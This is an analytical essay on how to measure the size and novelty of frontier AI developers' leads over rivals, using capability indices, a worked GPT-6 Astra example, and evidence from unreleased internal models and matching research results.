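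Despite the title, Dborin doubted the forecast. The same calculation on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis made available gave an average lag of just under five months, with an almost flat trend line. Much of the narrowing had come from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most other measures, the lag had grown moderately.

On the day the gap was supposed to close, the lag in Raschka's figures was 93 days. The flat line missed by a little under two months instead of three. The comparison is imperfect because Dborin used the Intelligence Index, while Raschka used the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis' scale for comparisons over time. But the forecast fails on either index, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on the October version of the Intelligence Index. The average over 18 measures is also an imperfect standard, because four of them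 are composite indices and some tests may count twice.

Other results from that summer show how much the choice of tests matters. A forum post, *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, redrew the plot with Epoch's index and got a noticeably different curve. It remarks that the version based on Artificial Analysis' index "seems to weirdly collapse at the end". *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model about level with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. That lag is nearly twice yaroslavvb's 3.4 months.

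Developers' own choice of tests can shorten the estimated lag further. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on its own tests, fixed in advance, but about two months behind on DeepSeek's reported results. Ihle found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Training towards the public tests may explain the difference, although some of the private results come from outside hosting services that might have run the open-weight models slightly badly. The lag also varies by field. For 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists estimates from four months on the general index to about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly, with computer security at six to seven.

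There is also reason to doubt that a straight-line decline in the lag would continue to zero. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that knew at once how to copy a new advance would still have to train a model. That might take three months, during which the leaders would move further ahead. A company that only copies therefore can't eliminate its lag, though one that makes its own discoveries might.

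*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new technique and jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did and close the gap. A trend line fitted to the closing part of a cycle will point to a gap of zero, but the next jump will soon widen it again. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months, which is at least consistent with large swings.

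Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. That time halved with each new era. This is evidence that copying is getting faster, but three eras give only two halvings, and a lag that keeps halving never reaches zero. Matching the first closed model of an era is also easier than matching the best closed model available by the time open-weight models catch up.

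### The size of a lead as well as its length

Two leads can both last five months but differ in size, with one at 8 points and the other at 2. An analyst can combine size and length by plotting the released model's score and the best rival's score over time and measuring the area between the curves until the rival catches up. This area, measured in point-months, represents the accumulated effect of the lead.

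In the invented case, company A is 8 points ahead of B for three months and 4 points ahead for another two, so the area is 8 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 32 point-months. A's curve stays flat at 160 even if A releases a better model in March, because that model's gain counts toward its own release.

Suppose company C releases a model 16 points ahead of its best rival, and the rival closes the gap after two months. That is also 32 point-months. But if a model becomes useful for some kind of attack at 158 points, and C's model is above that level and its rival is below it, C's release brings the danger forward by two months and A's by five. For a capability that matters only above a threshold, the time between the two companies reaching it is a better measure than the area. The area suits benefits that grow steadily with capability, such as help with everyday programming, although it counts the first week,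 when few customers have switched, as heavily as any other.

By 3 December, Fable 5.2 had led the best open-weight model by 31 points on the Progress Index for 24 days. The area between their score curves was therefore 744 point-days, and it will keep growing until the lead ends. This figure measures the lead over open-weight models only. To estimate what the public as a whole gained, an analyst would have to draw the lower curve through the best rival of any kind. The area would be smaller if a closed model had scored above 337, the best open-weight score.

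### When a month contains more progress

Every figure in months depends on the pace of progress. If progress has sped up, models improve more in three months of 2026 than in three months of 2024, so a lag that looks constant may hide a growing difference in ability.

There is good evidence of such a speed-up, especially in computer security. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites a British government assessment that cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, down from eight. A leader three months ahead can do tasks about 30% longer than its follower can if task length doubles every eight months, and about 68% longer if it doubles every four.

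Reporting a lead in both points and months shows how the conversion depends on the frontier's pace. On an index where the frontier rises 7 points a year, a three-month lead is worth 1.75 points, and at 14 points a year it is worth 3.5. If the pace doubled, a reader who saw only the months would conclude that nothing had changed, and one who saw only the points might think the follower had slowed down, though it was still three months behind. Epoch's two studies give a gap of 3.5 months, or 7 points, for the period since 2023 and four months, or 8 points, for early 2026. The two estimates are close in both units, though the studies used different methods and the margins of error are wide.

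Epoch AI cautions that the things people care about may not rise in proportion to its index. When it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a model 8 points ahead can do tasks about three times as long.

When progress is faster, a month of lead is still as useful to people who have to prepare. A hospital that needs ten weeks to test and install a security update needed ten weeks in 2024 as well. A three-month lead gives it the same time as before, but attackers' abilities will increase by more when the lead ends.

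## Subtracting the progress that rivals share

A launch announcement reports a model's gain over its predecessor. Subtracting the part of that gain that customers could already get from a rival leaves the part they could not, which is the model's lead over its rivals.

Let P be the predecessor's score and N the new model's score. Let R0 be the best rival's score on the day the predecessor came out, and R1 the best rival's score on the day the new model came out. All four scores should come from the same edition of one index. The developer's own gain is N − P, and since adding R1 and taking it away again changes nothing,

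N − P = (R1 − P) + (N − R1)

The own gain is the sum of the shared progress (R1 − P), which the best rival has also reached, and the novel remainder (N − R1), which no rival has reached.

In a hypothetical example, a developer's old model scored 140 and its new one scores 155. The best rival model scored 138 when the old model came out, and the best rival now scores 152. The developer can truthfully announce a 15-point improvement, but 12 of those points were already available from the rival. A customer who always uses the best model on the market gains 3 points from the release, going from 152 to 155.

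### Rivals outside the range

The equation always holds, but its parts can be read as shares of the developer's own gain only if the rival's score lies between the developer's old and new scores. The examples below compare the same developer with three different rivals.

| Rival's score now | R1 − P | N − R1 | Shared progress | Novel remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 158 | 18 | −3 | 15 | 0 |
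| 137 | −3 | 18 | 0 | 15 |

If a rival scores 158, it is ahead of the new model, and the raw formula gives 18 points of shared progress, which is more than the developer's own gain of 15. Subtracting gives −3, but the public can still use the rival's model and loses nothing from the release, so the novel remainder is zero and the developer's whole gain was catching up. The −3 is still worth reporting because it shows how far the developer is behind the rival.

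A rival at 137 is still behind the old model. The new model leads that rival by 18 points, but the public already had 3 of those from the old model, so the release adds 15. In every case, the novel remainder is N minus the higher of P and R1, or zero if that is negative. The rest of the developer's own gain is shared progress.

The choice of predecessor therefore often matters little. Comparing the new model with a two-year-old one instead of a more recent one can double the developer's apparent gain, but if the best rival has passed both older models, the novel remainder stays at 3 points. The predecessor does matter when the developer has released a model in between that beats every rival. If it released a model scoring 154 in the spring, the autumn release at 155 adds 1 point, although the year's releases together add 3.

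### The lead and the change in the lead

R0 has played no part so far. It shows how large the developer's lead used to be. In the example the lead was 140 − 138 = 2 points and is now 155 − 152 = 3, so it grew by 1. The same number comes from subtracting the rival's gain from the developer's:

(N − P) − (R1 − R0) = 15 − 14 = 1

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. To estimate how a job-training scheme affected wages in one town, they take the rise in wages there and subtract the rise in a similar town that had no scheme. The rise in the second town is their estimate of what would have happened anyway. In the same way, the rival's 14-point gain is an estimate of what the developer would have gained in an ordinary year. A gain of that size would have taken the developer to 154, and the one remaining point needs some other explanation, such as a new training method.

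The 3 measures what the release adds on launch day, while the 1 measures only the change in the developer's lead. If a developer has been 10 points ahead for years and stays 10 points ahead, its lead changes by zero, yet without its new model the best score available to the public would be 10 points lower. The change in the lead is useful for judging whether the developer has pulled further ahead of its rivals, but it does not measure the effect of the release.

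Difference-in-differences also assumes that, without the effect the analyst is trying to measure, both sides would have gained the same number of points. Economists call this strong assumption parallel trends. It often fails among AI developers. One company may be growing faster than another. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a listing of the group's research, Anthropic's spending on computing power is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If Anthropic gains on OpenAI in such a period, the difference may reflect its faster-growing spending rather than any particular model. A company that is behind may also find it easier to gain points, because it can copy what has worked for others.

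The timing of releases can also distort the estimate of a rival's progress. Suppose a rival releases a model every six months, each 7 points better than the last, for an average gain of 14 points a year. If the analyst measures from the day before one release to the day after the release a year later, the period includes three releases and the rival appears to gain 21 points. Measuring from the day after the first of those releases to the day before the last would include only one release, for an apparent gain of 7. Analysts can reduce this error by averaging over several start and end dates.

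Percentage scores can also make equal progress look unequal, because a rival whose score is near a test's ceiling gains fewer points for the same improvement. Scores from a capability index largely avoid this problem.

### Common causes

Rivals tend to improve together because they buy chips from the same few manufacturers, get training data from the same suppliers, read the same papers, and hire one another's staff. A new generation of chips might raise every large developer's score by 8 points in a year. Crediting those 8 points to each of five releases would count the same gain five times, because if any one release were cancelled, the other four models would still have it.

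This reasoning assumes that the rivals would have made the same progress without the developer, which is not quite true if they learned from its previous model. It also applies to only one release at a time. Suppose the best model last year scored 148, and this year five developers release models scoring 160, 159, 158, 157 and 156. Without the top model, the best available score would have been 159, so that release added one point. By the same measure, each of the other four added nothing. But if none of the five had been released, the best available score would still be 148, so together they added 12 points, even though their separate effects add up to one.

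Both figures are correct. A company deciding about its own release should use the figure for one release, while a government considering a rule that binds every company should use the joint figure. The small effect of each release therefore doesn't show that a general pause would achieve little.

### Evidence from 809 models

How much of AI progress comes from common causes is partly a question of fact. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate it from what individual companies contribute. They collected scores for 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated the computing power behind each model's training by multiplying its number of parameters by the amount of text it learned from, times six. Then they fitted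 this equation:

log-odds of score = β0 + βc × log(compute) + δ(period) + ν(developer) + ε(model)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of score / (1 − score). As in the capability indices, using them keeps the ceiling on scores from distorting the results. β0 is a constant, and βc is how much a tenfold increase in computing power adds to the log-odds. Mertens and colleagues put βc at 0.79, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

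The period term δ is how much better models from a later period perform, on average across developers, at the same computing power. The three periods each last roughly nine to twelve months. This term includes published methods and anything else that spreads through the field. The developer term ν, the "secret sauce" of the title, is a company's constant advantage over small developers at the same computing power and in the same period. It could come from better data, private techniques or good engineering. The model term ε is whatever remains, such as special tuning, luck, or an advantage that a company had only in some years.

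Dividing a term by βc (0.789) converts it into computing power on a log scale. The term for the last period is 0.692, and 10 to the power of 0.692/0.789 is 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much computing power to match a score from late 2024.

The study attributes 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to computing power. The best model's score on the adjusted test rose from 30.2% in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), an increase of about 2.5 in log-odds.

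| Source of the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 |
| Shared efficiency gains | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |

Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between these two models, which by itself accounts for more than the whole rise. The remaining figure is negative because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 70B was relative to other Meta models.

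The results for all 809 models are different because most of them are far from the frontier. Computing power explains 32% of the variation among them, and nearly half remains in the model term. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14–18% of performance differences to company effects, though the share reaches 34% in some subsets of the data. Private techniques mattered most in making small models good. The two most efficient developers in the study, Nvidia and Microsoft, each got about 60 times as much out of their computing power as small developers did.

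The 7.5-fold gain depends on which models go into the calculation. Applying the same formula to the paper's regression for major developers alone gives a gain of about 2.2-fold, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. For those developers' larger models, it gives about 51-fold. In the full sample, the entire gain came between the first and second periods, with none after that. The computing figures for the big closed models are outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, but scaling remains the main source of frontier progress when those estimates are excluded.

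Another reason for caution in applying the study to releases is that computing power is a common cause of progress only to the extent that rivals can buy it too. If one company had all the chips, a study of this kind could attribute 90% of frontier progress to computing power even though rivals shared none of that progress. The result does suggest that a rival with equal resources could have produced most of the gain.

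### What this implies for the length of a lead

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to computing power. For example, they estimate that OpenAI's advantage over small developers is 0.805 in log-odds and Anthropic's is 0.740, a difference equivalent to OpenAI getting 1.2 times as much from the same computing power. If both companies triple their computing power each year, that puts Anthropic about two months behind. The standard errors are around 0.7, ten times the difference between the companies, so the data do not establish that either was more efficient, but they make it hard to argue that technique alone gave one of them a long lead.

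Records of which model was ahead appear to confirm this. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. Bogaart and colleagues put the second-longest stay after GPT-4's, by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months.

However, a model can lose the top place to a newer model from its own developer. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that each set a record on release, and in seven of the 12 changes of leader, OpenAI replaced its own model. Counting by company instead of by model, OpenAI led for seven months, from 16 April to 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it, and then for six months, from 11 December 2025 until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. So a company that releases often can stay ahead for half a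 year, even though each of its models leads only briefly. The shorter, per-model figure is a better measure of the effect of one release, because a company that had withheld that model might still have released the next.

The "secret sauce" data end in March 2025, before any of today's leading models were released. The researchers also left out ten reasoning models because they couldn't measure the computing power these models use while answering. With the ten included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 a year among reasoning models. The faster pace began with a method that OpenAI introduced and its rivals soon adopted, so some progress that now counts as shared was private to OpenAI in 2024. The 80–90% figure may therefore be too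 high for current models, and nobody has yet repeated the study on them.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Almost thirteen months later, on 3 September 2026, it began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra, at first only to businesses (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). If we take Anthropic and Google as the rivals, the Epoch Capabilities Index has nearly all the data needed for the calculation.

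GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra 166, an own gain of 16 points. In August 2025 the best rival was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 145.8, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 144.4. By September 2026 the best rival was Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, which had come out two days before Astra. So P = 150, N = 166, R0 = 145.8 and R1 = 164, and

16 = 14 + 2

Anthropic's customers already had 14 of the 16 points. The novel remainder was 2 points, or an eighth of the own gain.

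The scores for the older models come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September. Astra and Fable 5.1 were too new for that edition, so their scores come from Lee's report on Astra. The error from mixing editions is probably small, because a later refit moved Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1 by only about half a point from their earlier scores of 146.2 and 143.8.

Splitting the result by rival shows how poorly parallel trends would have served here.

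| Rival | Score in August 2025 | Score in September 2026 | Shared progress | Novel remainder | OpenAI's lead before | OpenAI's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 144.4 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 164 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 14 | 2 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Google | 145.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 7.1 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 8.9 |

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic shrank by 3.6 points, while its lead over Google grew by 4.7. An analyst using difference-in-differences would conclude that OpenAI had an exceptional year if the comparison were Google, but a poor one if it were Anthropic. Anthropic's faster growth in computing power may explain part of its gain. Google's figure is partly due to timing, since its best public model in early September was from its smaller Flash line and the company announced Gemini 4 Carbon eight weeks later.

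The novel remainder is much less sensitive to such problems, because calculating it requires only the best rival's score on one date. It also doesn't depend on which predecessor is used. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out in July and scores 161.1. Measured from Sol, the own gain is about 5 points and the shared progress about 3, but the novel remainder is still 2.

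Epoch's trend line offers another check. It stood at 150.1 when GPT-5 came out and at 165.3 when Astra did. Astra scored about 0.7 points above the trend, which is less than three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. That is consistent with a small remainder, but it is not independent evidence about rivals, because ten of the 13 models used to fit the line are OpenAI's. The line therefore mostly compares OpenAI's models with its own earlier ones.

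### How far the errors move the result

GPT-5's score has no interval because Epoch AI uses it to anchor the scale, so the uncertainty about GPT-5's ability is included in the other models' scores. For models near the top, the 90% intervals extend about three points either way. Claude Fable 5's, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. If the intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1 are about as wide, the own gain is between 13 and 19 points and the shared progress is between 11 and 17.

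The novel remainder is the difference between two uncertain scores. If their errors were independent, its 90% interval would be about −2 to 6 points, and Astra might have added nothing. But errors that the two models share cancel out, and Bogaart and colleagues' 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 implies a much narrower range. If errors are normally distributed, the 90% interval for a 2-point gap that is 99% certain to be above zero is about 0.6 to 3.4. That probability comes from Epoch's November edition, in which Astra scored 169 and the gap may have been closer to 3 points, which would make the interval about 0.9 to 5.1.

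Even at the top of that range, rivals already offered at least two thirds of the developer's own gain. That conclusion is fairly safe, but the exact size of the remainder is uncertain. The change in OpenAI's lead is even less certain. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro puts the lead in August 2025 anywhere from 2.4 to 5.9 points, so it may have shrunk by several points since then or hardly at all.

The remainder depends heavily on the release date. If OpenAI had released Astra three days earlier, on 31 August, the best rival would have been Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, because Fable 5.1 didn't come out until the next day. The remainder would have been 3.5 points instead of 2, making the release look almost twice as valuable, but the extra 1.5 points would have lasted only one day. An estimate for launch day should always include how long the remainder lasted.

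The other main index, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, gives a smaller remainder. On 1 September it had Fable 5.1 at 66 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. Three days later, after changes to the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 4 points above Sol but still behind Fable 5.1. On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra and Fable 5.1 level at 53, with Sol 6 points lower. Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 53 because the tests changed. On both versions that included Astra, OpenAI gained on Fable 5.1 but did not pass it.

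The 9 September results also allow the same subtraction test by test, with Sol as the predecessor.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival named | Shared progress | Novel remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 47 | 53 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 6 | 0 |
| Coding Agent Index | 55 | 62 | 62 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 7 | 0 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench-AA) | 60% | 69% | 67% (Grok 4.6) | 7 | 2 |
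| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 40% | 59% | 52% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 12 | 7 |

Astra added the most on command-line tasks, where it was 7 points ahead of Fable 5.1. On business workflows, its nearest rival was a model from SpaceX's xAI, which the comparison with Anthropic and Google leaves out. On GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, Astra scored about 45 rating points below Sol, the developer's older model. Users lose nothing from a drop like this as long as the developer keeps the old model available, but the public can lose a capability if the developer withdraws it.

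Astra's largest contribution on this index was a lower price. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $3.26 per task for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1, at the same score of 53. The subtraction used for capability also works for cost, if the release is compared with the cheapest rival at a given score instead of the best rival. By that measure, Astra saved $4.37 per task for anyone who needed that level of performance, although it added no points beyond what rivals had reached.

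On Epoch's index, where the remainder was positive, Astra held the record for 67 days, until Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. That is somewhat longer than the median for record holders. Astra's lead over rivals may have ended sooner, since Bogaart and colleagues gave a 28% chance that Claude Opus 5.5, which was available by late October, was more capable than Astra.

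## Capabilities that rivals hold but have not released

The calculation for GPT-6 Astra compared it with the best model customers could get from a rival. But developers finish models weeks or months before selling them, and never sell some of them. A developer's holding date for a capability is the date it first had that capability internally. Launch tables and public indices use release dates, so they can make a release look novel when a rival already has an equally good model in-house.

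Suppose the best models of two companies both score 150, and each company then builds one that scores 160.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes its model | 1 March | 8 March |
| Releases it | 1 April | 1 July |

Public comparisons would show A 10 points ahead for three months from 1 April. By that date, B had already had an equal model for more than three weeks, having reached 160 only seven days after A. If B had instead finished on 22 February, a week before A, A would still have had the same public lead.

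A's release gave customers a model scoring 160 between one week and three months sooner. The gain was three months if B would have waited until 1 July whatever A did. It was one week if, without A's release, B would have hurried and released its model on 8 April, after the same 31 days that A took between finishing and releasing. Only the holding dates matter for whether A could do something that nobody else could, and they show that it could for a week.

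### Models that stayed in-house in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, OpenAI already had an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI had credited ten new results in mathematics and computer science to "an internal version of Astra". OpenAI began releasing the model 33 days later, and it scored 166 on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5.1 had seemed to add 1.5 points that no rival had, because the best public model before it was Anthropic's own Fable 5, at 162.5. If the August version of Astra was about as good as the released one, Fable 5.1 added nothing to what OpenAI held.

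OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. A developer's own staff can still use a model while its release is delayed. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote on 5 September that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". In the same post, quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), he said that higher productivity had let OpenAI bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has a product to sell and may have exaggerated the six months. His post is stronger evidence that OpenAI had used Astra for long enough to change its plans.

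OpenAI already had a stronger model when it released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that on 1 September, two days before the release, the company set a new internal model to work on famous mathematical problems, a model it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI's next flagship to go on sale, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out 77 days later.

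However, a developer may hold a model that it is not ready to sell. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the plan because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If Anthropic had cancelled a release that autumn, customers probably could not have used GPT-6.1 Astra instead.

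Anthropic described an unreleased model, Model 2, in a Risk Report in August 2026. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains and doesn't intend to release. Staff nevertheless use it heavily for coding and generating data. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's report covers events only up to 15 July, so the company had Model 2 by then.

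Model 2's lead over Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest released model, depends on the test. On the capability index in Anthropic's report, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%. If the index has roughly the same units as Epoch AI's, and Mythos 5 was about level with Fable 5, Model 2 would have scored 164 on Epoch AI's index in mid-July. Fable 5.1 scored the same when it came out seven weeks later, and Astra scored 2 points higher. So Model 2 probably doesn't reduce Astra's novel remainder in general ability, but it might in research work, where the two companies have published no common test.

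### Matching results as evidence

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, but they can look at what developers produce with it. If two developers publish the same very hard result within days of each other, both must have had a model that could help produce it.

The clearest case is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was proposed in 1999 and concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. Under the hypothesis, any method of solving 3-SAT must take time that grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had refuted it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, links to OpenAI's manuscript, whose file name is dated 25 October, and says that Anthropic released its own paper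 later. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) went online at 05:12 UTC on 27 October, still the evening of the 26th in California. But an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) gives the same date for Claude's discovery.

OpenAI published some hours before Anthropic. If Anthropic had withheld its paper, anyone judging by publications would have concluded that OpenAI had an ability no rival had, even though Claude had found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI published. OpenAI may have found its proof before or after 16 October, so the publication dates don't show who was first.

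Neither laboratory could have brought the refutation forward by much. Without Anthropic, it would have appeared on the same day. Without OpenAI, it would have appeared a few hours later if Anthropic was about to publish anyway, and perhaps some weeks later if OpenAI's announcement had hurried Anthropic. These delays are short for a hypothesis that had stood for 27 years. The refutation also didn't give anyone a useful tool sooner. Voss reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every possibility only above 10^10,000 variables, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated an even higher threshold for OpenAI's algorithm, 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

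In November both companies also proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026).

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and announced their results two days apart. Neither had released its system to the general public. MathArena, a site that tests models on new competition problems, found that the best public model it tried scored about 13 points, too few for a bronze. A comparison of public models that week would therefore have greatly underestimated what both companies could do. The olympiad is good evidence because the organisers chose the six problems, so neither company could pick ones that suited its model. But a laboratory that did badly did not have to announce it, so the results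 show only that at least two companies had reached this level.

Matching results are weaker evidence if one laboratory knew what the other was doing. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios reports that OpenAI started work a week earlier, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and that it used roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish.

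Even a rumour that a problem is solvable makes spending millions of dollars on it more attractive. The episode is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI would have proved the result in September without the other group. It is still good evidence of when OpenAI had the model, since it must have had it by 1 September to start work that day.

### Simultaneous invention

The argument that each discoverer matters less when several people make the same discovery independently is more than a century old. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that inventions come when the earlier work they depend on is in place, regardless of who makes them. Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, argued that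 many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by several if the others working on the problem had not stopped when they saw the answer in print.

The main objection is that a list of simultaneous discoveries is a selected sample. It excludes discoveries that only one person was in a position to make, however many there are.

Suppose two laboratories try the same 1,000 open problems and each solves 100, with success at one independent of success at the other. On average, both would solve 10 of the same problems, and another 180 would be solved by only one laboratory. Those 180 of the 190 solved problems would have remained unsolved, at least in that period, without the laboratory that solved them. Someone who looks only at the 10 matches may miss this and conclude that the world could do without either laboratory. In practice, there are more matches because the same problems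 tend to be easier for both. The share of solved problems that both laboratories solved is more useful than a list of matches, but an analyst needs to know what each laboratory tried to calculate it.

*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, under a tenth of the problems it had given its AI. The two later matches with Anthropic may understate how many of the 372 Anthropic could have solved. Anthropic may not have tried most of them, or may have solved some without publishing, and it had little reason to finish its own solutions once OpenAI's were out. This last reason is Merton's point that publication stops many coincidences from happening. Counting matches can also overstate how often rivals make the same discoveries, because people notice coincidences more than single discoveries.

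A weaker result from a rival working on the same problem is better evidence about a single discovery. The number of steps needed to multiply two large tables of numbers grows as a power of their size. Computational Complexity reports that Google DeepMind got that power below 2.37117 in August 2026, and that OpenAI's October manuscripts included a method that brings it to 2.25. Google's result is direct evidence that it had tried the problem and got less far, so it probably had no method as good as OpenAI's in August, though it might have caught up by October.

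### Putting limits on a holding date

Analysts rarely learn exactly when a rival first had a capability, but they can often find a date by which the rival must have had it, and sometimes a date when it still didn't.

A dated result gives the latest date by which a developer must have had the capability behind it, and the time that the work took can move that date earlier. In an article on its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic says that a team of agents took a little under two weeks, using an internal research model "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1". Anthropic must therefore have had a model of that level nearly two weeks before the agents finished. File names can also give an earlier date, as with some of the manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October, whose file names are dated 23 September.

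System cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, provide limited evidence of unreleased capabilities. Anthropic publishes one each time it releases a model, so the date on the cover is a release date. The text may also include an earlier date. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, says that the model finished training in August 2022. Risk reports are more informative because they can cover models that are not generally available. For example, Anthropic described heavy internal use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

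Checkpoints are copies of a model that its developer saves during training. They can show that a capability existed well before the model was finished, but outsiders usually can't tell which model a checkpoint belongs to. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company tries its models on open problems during development, and that it was evaluating an unreleased model when it found its disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, which was published in May. If that model was an early version of Astra, OpenAI had part of Astra's ability more than three months before the release, but if it was a different model, the result isn't evidence of when OpenAI had that ability in Astra.

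It is harder to show that a rival lacked a capability than that it had one. A failed attempt or a low score on an internal test with a known date is good evidence, but companies rarely publish either. The release of a weaker model proves little, because the company may already have a better one. OpenAI, for example, was already using something better when it put Astra on sale.

An analyst who uses such evidence to estimate when a rival gained a capability will overstate or understate how novel the new release was.

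| Choice | Error in the rival's holding date | Effect on the release's novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Use the date of the rival's system card | Too late, often by months | Overstates it |
| Use the date of a published result | Too late, by the time the work and checking took | Overstates it slightly |
| Treat an early checkpoint as the finished model | Too early | Understates it |
| Accept a staff member's boast about an internal model | Probably too early | Understates it |

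If a rival needs 10,000 agents to do what a new model does for the price of a subscription, counting the capability as already held understates what the release gives ordinary customers. The cost of a result can vary widely. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August results, at the prices it charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, but millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes.

### Choosing a comparison window

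An analyst who has no direct evidence of when a rival first held a capability can work backwards from the rival's next release. The analyst sets a comparison window after the release being assessed and counts any rival model that comes out within it as already held on release day. For example, if rivals usually take 60 days to release a finished model, a rival model that comes out 40 days after the assessed release was probably finished before that release.

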